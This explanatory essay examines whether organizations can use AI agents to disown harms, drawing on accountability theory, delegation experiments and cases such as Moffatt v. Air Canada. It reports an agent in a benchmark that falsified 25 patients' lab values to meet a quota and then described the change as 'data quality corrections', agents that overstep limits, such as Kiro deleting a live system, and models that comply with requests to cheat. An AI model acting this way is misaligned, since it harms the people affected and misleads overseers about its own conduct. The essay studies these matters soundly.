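# Will firms and governments use AI agents to avoid answering for what they do?

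## What it means to answer for an AI agent's act

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms and governments have begun to let agents deny insurance claims, spend money, change computer systems and award contracts. An agent's deployer is the firm or public body that puts it to work and sets its goal, access and permissions. The developer is the company that builds the underlying model or the agent product. When an agent harms somebody, its deployer may be tempted to say that the agent did it. Whether anyone is then left to answer for the harm depends on what "answering" means, and people use the word in several ways.

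In an invented case, a health insurer puts an agent in charge of claims and tells it to keep the year's claim costs within budget. The agent can read medical files and policy documents, approve or refuse payment, and write to patients. In October, with the budget nearly spent, it refuses to pay for a course of infusions that a patient's doctor has ordered and that the policy covers. It writes to the patient that there is insufficient evidence of medical need. Nobody at the insurer told the agent to refuse infusions, and nobody read the letter before it went out.

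The insurer probably pays, if the patient has the time and money to press the claim. It is less clear who must explain the refusal. The employee who answers the phone can read out the letter, but an honest explanation would have to mention the budget, which that employee may know nothing about. The claims director can change the practice, by loosening the target or having a doctor check refusals, but may never hear of this patient. The director could deserve the blame, or the developer could if it sold the product as fit for unsupervised claims work, or conceivably nobody does.

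These questions can have different answers in the same case. The insurer might settle with the patient and leave the instruction as it was, so that the next patient gets the same letter. It might explain the mistake in full and owe nothing if the patient suffered no loss that the law recognizes. Or an employee with no say over the budget might lose their job over the mistake.

### Accountability, answerability and liability

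*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) gives the most useful definition of accountability for this purpose. For Bovens, an actor is accountable to a forum if it has to explain what it did and defend it, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and there may be consequences for the actor afterwards. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. The definition comes from the study of government, and Bovens was writing about the European Union, but it fits a firm just as well. In the invented case, the insurer is the actor, and the forum might be a court or an insurance regulator.

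The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. An insurer that publishes its refusal rates is being transparent, but it is not being held to account unless a particular forum examines the figures. Consulting patient groups before the agent goes live is participation, whereas accountability in this sense comes after the act. Bovens also insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information. The consequences need not be punishments. Ombudsmen in many countries get people redress even though they cannot impose formal sanctions.

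Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify an act to those affected, or to a forum that can respond. Scholars differ slightly on where it fits within accountability. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word for the opening step, in which the actor gives reasons, while Bovens connects it with the forum's power to question those reasons. The difference matters to the patient because an insurer can meet a bare duty to give reasons by printing one in a refusal letter, from which the patient learns very little. The patient is much better off if they can ask what evidence was missing and somebody at the insurer has to answer.

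Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear another legal consequence, whether or not anyone explains the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must compensate leaves out much of what makes responsibility useful. Liability gives an organization a reason to prevent harm, but, as *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out, it influences the agent's act through the organization. The prospect of a lawsuit helps the patient only if somebody at the insurer responds by limiting what the agent may refuse.

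Even when a forum exists, it may struggle to find the right actor, because so many people contribute to what a large organization does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. This is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes several ways around it. A forum can hold to account the organization itself, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she contributed. Courts often choose the organization because they then don't have to work out what each person did. A court can order the insurer to pay, for example, without learning who chose the budget target or who decided that refusals could go out unread. Bovens finds it fairest to hold individuals to account for their own contributions, but the forum must then establish what those were.

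### Where complaints stop and where blame lands

The writer and economist Dan Davies coined the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) for an arrangement that keeps people affected by a decision from complaining to anyone who could change it. One of Davies's examples, quoted in the essay *Accountability Sinks*, is an airline passenger who loses a seat to someone with more frequent flyer points. The passenger can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant can only follow rules set higher up, and company policy does not let the passenger speak to anyone with more authority.

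Davies writes that a sink "has to break a link" (quoted in *Accountability sinks*, Working Library's reading note on the book). It must keep the affected person's feedback from affecting how the system operates. Davies adds what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a claims director who has left the insurer can no longer change the budget target but can still explain it to a court.

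Checking for the broken link is a practical test, and the insurer could pass half of it. Suppose its appeals desk reverses wrong refusals within a week. The patient gets the infusions, so there is a link back to the individual decision. But if the desk never reports to whoever sets the agent's goal, the link to the practice is still missing, and wrongly refused patients who do not appeal go without treatment.

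An accountability sink can arise without anyone intending it. In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol Airport without import papers, and airport staff put them all into an industrial shredder on an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry. In Davies's reconstruction, the officials had presumed that such destruction would be rare and would serve mainly as a threat to make shippers careful with their paperwork. The airline KLM later called the order unethical and said its employees had acted "formally correctly". A system can also withhold blame without being a sink, as long as information about problems still reaches people who can fix them. *Accountability Sinks* gives the example of the blameless reports that Google's engineers write after an outage, which set out the causes without accusing any individual so that people go on reporting problems.

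A different worry is that nobody may deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over it. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not. A machine that learns in use fits neither case. If an adaptive elevator strands an executive on the 34th floor, neither its maker nor the building's operator could have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, where blame seems due for a harm but no person meets the usual conditions. In a footnote, he allows that the maker might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. That concession matters for the insurer because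 it could easily have foreseen that some refusals would be wrong, even though it could not have foreseen this one.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term for a human operator who takes the blame for a system he or she had little control over, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car. The local police chief nonetheless said early on that Uber was likely not at fault, and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been looking at a phone, so was not simply a scapegoat. Elish's point is that the structure of such systems protects the technology's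 reputation and shifts blame to the nearest human. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a nurse who has to sign off several hundred of the agent's refusals a day.

### Giving a goal instead of a method

Rulebooks also produce wrongful refusals, but a person wrote the rules. An insurer might pay for infusions only when two specialists have signed the request. The patient's lawyer can ask to see that rule and ask its author to defend it. An ordinary claims program also has an author, and Matthias observes that its programmer can explain it line by line. With an agent, the deployer supplies the goal and the agent chooses the method, so there may be no person who chose the harmful act.

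Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call this property underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told concretely how. They list three more marks of agency: acting on the world without a human in between, pursuing a quantifiable objective, and making decisions that depend on one another over time. The insurer's agent has all of them. None is wholly new, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says of a similar list. The novelty is that one general-purpose system combines them. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility onto it. They note that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

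In experiments, AI agents have found harmful methods that nobody asked for. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave twelve models 40 simulated jobs in which a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, a target not very different from a budget for claims. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified; the other 25 had a lab value of 10.5, just over the cut-off of 10.0. The agent decided that these values were probably data entry errors, overwrote all 25 and reported "data quality corrections". Its instructions demanded the quota but also told it to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria. Across the benchmark, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero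 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models have since replaced several of the twelve, and Li and colleagues warn that the figures do not estimate how often such violations happen in real deployments.

The person who gives the goal may also prefer not to know the method. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying earned them a few cents more. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% were. When they only turned a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, since the dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The 15% may not carry over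 to firms, because deployers mostly write their instructions in ordinary language. When participants did that, only about a quarter asked for dishonesty, and they asked it of machines no more than of people. But about half of the human agents refused when asked to cheat fully, despite a financial incentive to comply, while the language models, which were older ones such as GPT-4, overwhelmingly complied. A human claims clerk might likewise have been unwilling to deny the infusions.

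People still shape what an agent does after they have set its goal. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which measured what software agents do with vague instructions, reports that they tend to act when they ought to ask. But the same model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs under one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and in only 10.5% under another. People choose the harness and decide whether the agent may send letters without a person reading them first. An insurer that cannot explain why the agent refused this patient can still identify who made those choices, if it kept track of them.

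### Disowning an act in court, in public and inside the organization

A deployer can try to disown an agent's act in three settings. Bovens stresses that different forums apply different criteria, so an excuse that fails in one may succeed in another.

A deployer that makes this excuse in court faces an opponent and a specific legal question. If the patient sues under the policy, the court will decide whether the policy covers infusions, and it hardly matters whether a person or an AI agent refused them. Medsker and Virmani (2026) recount in *The accountability vacuum* how Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the airline was not responsible for it. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the customer C$812. Other legal doctrines depend on what somebody knew or intended, and under those the deployer may benefit if no person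 chose the act.

Often nobody can compel an answer in public. The insurer can tell a reporter that an autonomous system made an error, and may not have to explain further. Medsker and Virmani object that "autonomous behavior" seems to explain a failure but identifies no one responsible for it, and hides the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment. Using such an explanation deliberately is a form of agency laundering, which means handing a decision to a process and then presenting the result as the process's own. A company can also publicly blame a person instead of the agent. After Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage, the company attributed the outage to "user error" by an engineer whose permissions were too broad.

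Inside the organization, the excuse can work even if nobody says it. The claims department regards the refusal as a software problem, the software team says it did not set the budget, and both turn to other work. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to switch them off. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that nobody may end up responsible for decisions even when staff are competent and attentive, because agents produce them faster than people can review them. It considers making the organization as a whole responsible instead of assigning individual decisions to anyone, but argues that this only formalizes the vacuum. An insurer that did this could lose to the patient in court, pay promptly, and still have no employee whose job was to check the budget instruction.

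## The case that organizations will disown what their agents do

An insurer may have nobody checking the budget instruction it gives an AI agent just because nobody thought to. Those who worry most about AI agents expect organizations to come to like this arrangement, because whoever sets an agent's target can keep the savings while any harm seems to come from the agent. This can happen without a plan and without unusually dishonest managers.

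Medsker and Virmani describe the resulting failure as "everyone's and no one's". They trace it to three things: no single actor controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than people can intervene, and existing legal and ethical rules are designed for humans making decisions one after another. They object to the word "autonomous" partly because it has two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law and so bear responsibility. An insurer that says its agent acted autonomously may be correct in the engineers' sense, but listeners may take it to mean that the agent can bear responsibility.

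### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Much of this argument is older than AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability because people who were to blame for a harm increasingly failed to answer for it, some because they were puzzled about who was at fault and others because they were avoiding blame. She identified four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisited for machine learning. Agents raise some of these barriers much more than others.

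The problem of many hands was already serious in 1996, when several teams might write parts of a program that also relied on other companies' software and hardware. Cooper and colleagues add that firms now build on general-purpose models that others trained, and that it is hard to say who is at fault when a model fails in a use its maker never specified. An agent can add more contributors. The insurer's agent might combine one company's model with another's harness and a third's medical records system, and pursue a goal that the insurer's own staff wrote. But Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

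Software makers also excused errors as "bugs", supposedly an unavoidable part of programming. Machine learning made the excuse more plausible, because even a good model is wrong some of the time. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the engineers behind a skin cancer detector that is right 94% of the time can dismiss any particular mistake as part of the expected 6%. The excuse fits agents badly in the cases that matter most here. An agent that refuses infusions to stay within budget is pursuing the target the insurer gave it, not malfunctioning. But a patient with one refusal letter cannot tell whether the agent was pursuing that target or made a random mistake, so the insurer can still call the refusal a glitch.

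Agents do most to strengthen the barrier to accountability that Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat. People blame computers partly because computers have taken over tasks from humans in responsible positions. Once people have found one explanation for a harm, they also tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Her comparison was easy to accept when programs followed rules somebody had written. An agent looks much more like a culprit, because it picks its own steps, writes letters and gives reasons for what it did.

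Nissenbaum's remaining barrier, ownership without liability, is the software industry's practice of claiming strong property rights in its products while disclaiming responsibility for them in the license terms. Agents change little here, because a license between the insurer and a developer does not cancel the patient's policy. But Cooper and colleagues report a newer variant in which makers blame the user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Medsker and Virmani see something similar in rules that require an employee to approve an agent's actions, since the approval gives the organization both a legal defense and a person to blame.

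### Agency laundering, condition by condition

Nissenbaum's barriers explain why an excuse might work. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019) try to specify when making one is wrong. They begin with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To escape the anger of the subject's supporters, the chair hands the decision to a committee of people who already want it gone. When the supporters complain, the chair says the committee decided.

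This counts as agency laundering because it meets five conditions, all of which the insurer could also meet. The launderer must be morally responsible for the matter, as the insurer is for deciding claims. It must ensure that something else, such as a committee or an agent, plays a real part in causing the outcome. It must attribute morally relevant qualities to that thing, for instance by telling patients that the agent reviews medical evidence impartially. These steps must obscure how much the launderer contributed, which in the insurer's case means the budget target. As a result, the launderer must fail to account adequately for what happened, as the insurer would if its letter mentioned insufficient evidence but left out the budget.

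The failure to account separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A chair who believes in departmental democracy may set up a committee knowing how it will vote, and owes colleagues an explanation only for setting it up. Likewise, the insurer would not be laundering if it told patients that it had capped spending and put an agent in charge of enforcing the cap, even if they disliked the answer.

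Public bodies can do this too. The Houston school district dismissed teachers based on scores from a company's proprietary formula. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district refused to correct any single score because it would have had to pay to recalculate everyone's. It defended the formula as a reliable measure of students' progress, but that is different from measuring how much a particular teacher contributed to that progress. Rubel and colleagues add that a company can launder its agency by appealing to a responsibility gap. For example, a toymaker that says nobody could have predicted what its learning robot would do draws attention away from its own decision to sell the robot without fully testing it.

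### Why it can pay not to know

Laundering does not require a plan like the department chair's. Suppose the insurer's claims director sets the budget and leaves the method to the agent, which is the point of using an agent. The director asks for a monthly report on costs but never for a sample of refusals. Costs fall and the director gets a bonus. When a reporter finds patients who went without treatment, the director says that nobody foresaw it. That may well be true, and none of the steps looks unusual.

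Something similar can happen without software. A Working Library recounts Davies's example of Fox News, which repeatedly spread false stories about Dominion's voting machines. Nobody there seems to have explicitly decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to do whatever kept audience numbers up, and that led to the false stories.

Not knowing about a harm does not always excuse a company. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target users in an antisemitic category. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true, but they still call it laundering, because Facebook had built a system that sold advertising with as little human checking as possible. In their view, a company's responsibility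 depends on what it could reasonably have found out as well as on what it knew. By that standard, the claims director gains nothing by not looking. In practice, though, somebody would have to show what the director could have found out, and if the director never asked for a sample, there is no report to use as evidence.

Some invented figures show how much this deliberate ignorance could be worth. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, averaging $4,000 each, and one patient in ten appeals and wins. The insurer pays those patients $400,000 and keeps $3.6 million. A rival that samples its own agent's refusals and corrects the mistakes gives up the $3.6 million and also pays the reviewers. The first insurer can charge lower premiums and win customers, who cannot see why it is cheaper. Its managers may sincerely conclude that they have the better agent, and the rival's managers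 may drop the reviews to keep up, without either company adopting a policy of refusing valid claims.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a loosely related process. People in the model choose AI agents to act for them, and their choices determine how common each kind of agent becomes. An agent that increases cooperation at first can eventually make cooperative preferences rarer, which reduces demand for such agents. The model is not about firms or blame, so it supports only the general point that people's separate choices can drive out a well-behaved agent even if nobody intends that.

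In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) ask why anyone would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors, who cost more and leave the employer liable, if the law excused companies for their AI's mistakes. They argue that companies should be liable, and the commercial incentive they describe exists only where the law does excuse companies. The insurer's $3.6 million is also a reason not to look only while a company that did not know suffers less than one that did. If regulators fined insurers equally for the wrongful refusals they had noticed and the ones they had not, and caught enough of them, reviewing refusals would be cheaper. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, because it motivates whoever is best placed to prevent a harm to take great care.

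### What people ask machines to do

The best evidence that people will exploit an open-ended instruction comes from die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only 15% were when they instructed a machine by setting a dial. The researchers ran 13 experiments across four main studies, mostly with American participants. In the first study, 597 people were each given the same ten rolls. An honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60. About half of the participants who chose a set of examples to train the machine on were honest. Honesty also dropped among people who gave the machine a rule for each possible roll. The researchers had not expected that, since a person who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can hardly deny asking for a false report.

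In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could report for themselves instead, and about half did. Those who chose the machine cheated at nearly the same rates as in the first study, so the effect does not depend on forcing people to delegate.

The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. A person who moved the dial one notch counts as dishonest, as does a person who demanded maximum profit. To cheat with rules, a participant had to enter at least one false number. Part of the difference may therefore come from people who used the dial without quite realizing they were asking for lies. That is not very reassuring about organizations, because a director who sets a budget may not quite realize when it amounts to asking for lies.

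In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as human agents. A fourth study repeated the design with taxes instead of dice. Across the two studies, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 followed about 95% of them in the dice study and about 60% in the tax study. Of the warnings the researchers tested, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best, but a user who wants the agent to cheat is unlikely to add one.

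Independent researchers do not seem to have published a replication, and the tax study is the closest thing to one so far. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The gap is small, and the dice study found no clear difference. Other research on delegation has mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present. The paper itself found that delegation can make people behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss.

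These experiments involved individuals playing for small sums, with no boss, auditor or customer to think about. An organization has far more to lose if it is caught, and more people who might object. But it can also divide a decision among more people, until nobody feels they made it. Köbis and colleagues say their tasks left out such complications, including collusion, so the experiments cannot show which of these effects is stronger in a real company.

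### Whether people accept the excuse

In the die-roll experiments, nobody had to face a victim and blame the machine. The experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl 2022) came closer to that situation. Participants solved logic puzzles, then decided whether another person's pay would depend on their own performance or on an agent's. The agent was either a fellow participant or an algorithm programmed to perform equally well. The person affected could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay as a reward or punishment. After a bad outcome, delegators were treated more leniently if a machine had failed than if a human had. They apparently did not expect this, because their decisions to delegate did not differ significantly between machines and people. A firm with lawyers and a press office might recognize the advantage sooner.

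Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found something close to the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies, about 1,800 people judged a lending error at a bank, such as discrimination against applicants, where a team of two had handled the loans. On a 100-point scale, participants put 7 to 14 points more responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined being that human. This seems to be because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. The researchers did not preregister these studies, and participants were reacting to imagined events. Still, the results suggest that a bank could fail to shift public blame onto its AI. The studies compared team members and did not ask about the bank, so it might still avoid blame itself. Blaming the loan officer is consistent with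 Elish's moral crumple zone.

### Managers already have people to blame

A skeptic can reply that organizations don't need AI for any of this. Managers have always been able to set a target, ignore how it is met and blame a subordinate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to choose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. Feier and colleagues cite work in which delegators shifted blame onto people who had no real power over the outcome. A Working Library, which raises the same concern about AI, acknowledges that organizations were already good at avoiding blame and that AI only lets them do more of it.

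The skeptic is right that the practice is old, but human subordinates are less convenient than AI agents. They often refuse, as most did when told to cheat fully. A claims clerk who goes along with wrongful refusals may still complain to colleagues, keep copies of emails or testify that the order came from above. Clerks also cost money, which limits how many decisions a manager can hand over. Köbis and colleagues point out that if machines make delegation cheap and frequent, total dishonesty can rise even if people are no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human. In another of their experiments, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

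Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, a difference that favors the skeptic. A manager can hint to a clerk in a corridor that fewer claims should get through this month, but somebody usually has to type an agent's instructions.

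## The case that the law already holds deployers responsible

A typed instruction is good evidence, but a patient who sues over a refusal may not need it. Many claims against companies do not depend on which employee or machine carried out an act, or why. This is the main reason to think "the agent did it" is a losing defense. Even if the claims director convinced a reporter that nobody foresaw the wrongful refusals, the insurer could still lose in court.

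In the simplest version of this view, Schneier and Sanders write that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them as such. A company has to honor a contract that its human representative signs in its name, and they think the same should hold when the representative is software. This is a view about what the law should do, and how much of it is already law depends on the type of legal claim.

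### Contracts and statements

The patient's easiest claim is for breach of contract. The patient has to show that the policy was valid, that they paid the premiums, that the insurer failed to pay for something the policy covers, and that they lost money as a result. The patient doesn't have to prove what the insurer knew or how careful it was, and the insurer would also be in breach if it never replied at all.

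AI agents can also commit their deployers to new contracts. In the ordinary law of agency, a principal (the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts) must honor a deal if it gave the agent authority to make it, or led the other side to reasonably believe it had. Legislators have made this simpler for software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A hospital whose purchasing agent orders too many infusion pumps therefore cannot get out of the order just because nobody read it.

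A company may also have to pay for what its software tells people. The best-known example is the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already traveled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

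The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires that the speaker owed the listener a duty of care, the statement was untrue or misleading, the speaker made it negligently, the listener reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and people often misattribute those words to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was even broader, since it would also have excused the airline for information from its human staff.

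The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. The airline did not have to explain why the chatbot was wrong.

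The decision has little formal weight. Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind the courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada told the press it would comply, so no higher court considered the question. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The finding of negligence also rested on little evidence, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used and never tried to show that it had tested the chatbot. An airline with good testing records would have had a better case on negligence, though blaming the chatbot would still not have helped.

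### Answering for employees and for careless deployment

If one of the insurer's clerks carelessly loses a medical report and the delay harms a patient, the insurer may have to pay even if it hired, trained and supervised the clerk well. This is vicarious liability, one party's liability for another's wrong. The claimant must show that someone committed a wrong, that this person was an employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong happened in the course of the job. The doctrine fits an AI agent badly, because it is not an employee and, as it is not a person, it cannot commit a legal wrong.

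Negligence avoids this difficulty because it concerns the deployer's own conduct. The claimant must show that the deployer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a real loss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defenses, explains that a defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. The patient could argue that the insurer did this when it set a tight budget and let refusals go out unread. The patient would not need to work out why the agent refused this particular claim.

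Ayres and Balkin compare a deployer's liability for negligence to an employer's liability for failing to train or supervise staff. They would also let courts consider whether a company should have used AI for the task at all. But a deployer that tested its agent thoroughly and checked a sample of its decisions may well win a negligence case, even if the agent did real harm. If the deployer is a public body, immunity may block the claim before a court considers whether the deployer was negligent.

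### Why Ayres and Balkin want objective standards

Some legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An AI agent has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape such a rule by having an agent make the statement. Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, want courts to prevent this by using objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking.

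In much of the law, courts already judge people by an objective standard rather than by what they intended. A driver who falls short of reasonable care is negligent even if the driver meant well, and judges read a contract as a reasonable person would have understood it. Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to apply such a standard to AI. A court could treat an agent as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the court could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the agent acted reasonably.

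Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on why courts consider intent. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant understood the fear the messages would cause, because people unsure of what the law allowed might otherwise censor themselves. They argue that an AI program has no political liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear of a lawsuit. But the company that runs it certainly might. Ayres and Balkin accept that readers have an interest in receiving information, but point out that courts do not excuse a malicious libel just because people wanted to read it.

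Ayres and Balkin also propose a general principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A firm that used AI to manage clients' savings, for example, would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser. This would address much of the worry that deployers will disown their AI agents' decisions, but they are recommending the principle to courts, not reporting that courts have adopted it. It is close to existing contract law but much further from the law on hacking and other crimes, where statutes often require intent.

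### Developers and defective products

If the agent itself was faulty, the patient might sue the developer. In an American product liability case, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant sold a product that was defective when sold and that the defect caused an injury. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design, instructions or warnings. Manufacturing defects are the easiest for claimants, because the seller is liable for an item that departs from its intended design, no matter how careful the seller was. A design claim usually requires the court to weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. Courts also tend to reject product claims for purely financial losses, so a patient whose only harm was the cost of the infusions would probably fail.

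Courts have not settled whether a language model is a product. After a teenager, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, his mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the companies argued, among other things, that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025. The mother's lawyers wrote in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the core issue was whether the language model was a defective product. No jury decided that question, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

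Many scholars doubt that rules like these can work for AI, because nobody can fully predict or explain what it does. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, attributes much of this doubt to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new law. Herbosch argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted changes.

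Causation is the best example. Suppose the patient's illness gets worse after the insurer refuses the infusions. It may be impossible to prove that the infusions would have helped, but the same uncertainty arises when patients sue doctors for poor treatment, and courts have found ways to decide those cases. Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help claimants a great deal because they would not have to show that the developer had been careless.

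Herbosch does see special difficulties with very complex systems, and with systems that mostly benefit people other than those who would pay for the harm, where full liability could discourage worthwhile uses. Schneier and Sanders are less concerned. They expect liability could make many AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and they are content with that if such systems cannot be trusted. The comparison with malpractice is only partly reassuring, because malpractice cases are slow and expensive and often depend on competing experts, so a patient with a valid claim may be unable to afford to pursue it.

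### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court went further than the tribunal in *Moffatt* by not requiring the claimants to prove that the company was careless. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, Munich's regional court considered the AI Overviews that Google shows above its ordinary search results. In January 2026, when users typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and a related company to businesses they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither of them.

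The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the lawyers to an online form. They filled in the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. In the meantime, another similar overview had appeared.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, as a search engine does, not that the AI was responsible for itself. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law treats a conventional search engine as an indirect participant in a violation, liable only after somebody notifies it of an obvious one. Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

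LG München I held Google directly liable. The overview had used its own words and structure, given readers advice, and made claims that were in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google had to accept the results as its own. The court compared a reader who does not follow the links to someone who reads only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline even if a careful reader could discover the truth. And if users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google said.

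Earlier courts had been lenient with search engines because the internet would be unusable without them and because they cannot investigate every page they list. Neither reason applied here, since people can find pages without an overview and Google can compare an overview with its own sources. The court was also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for the rest. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

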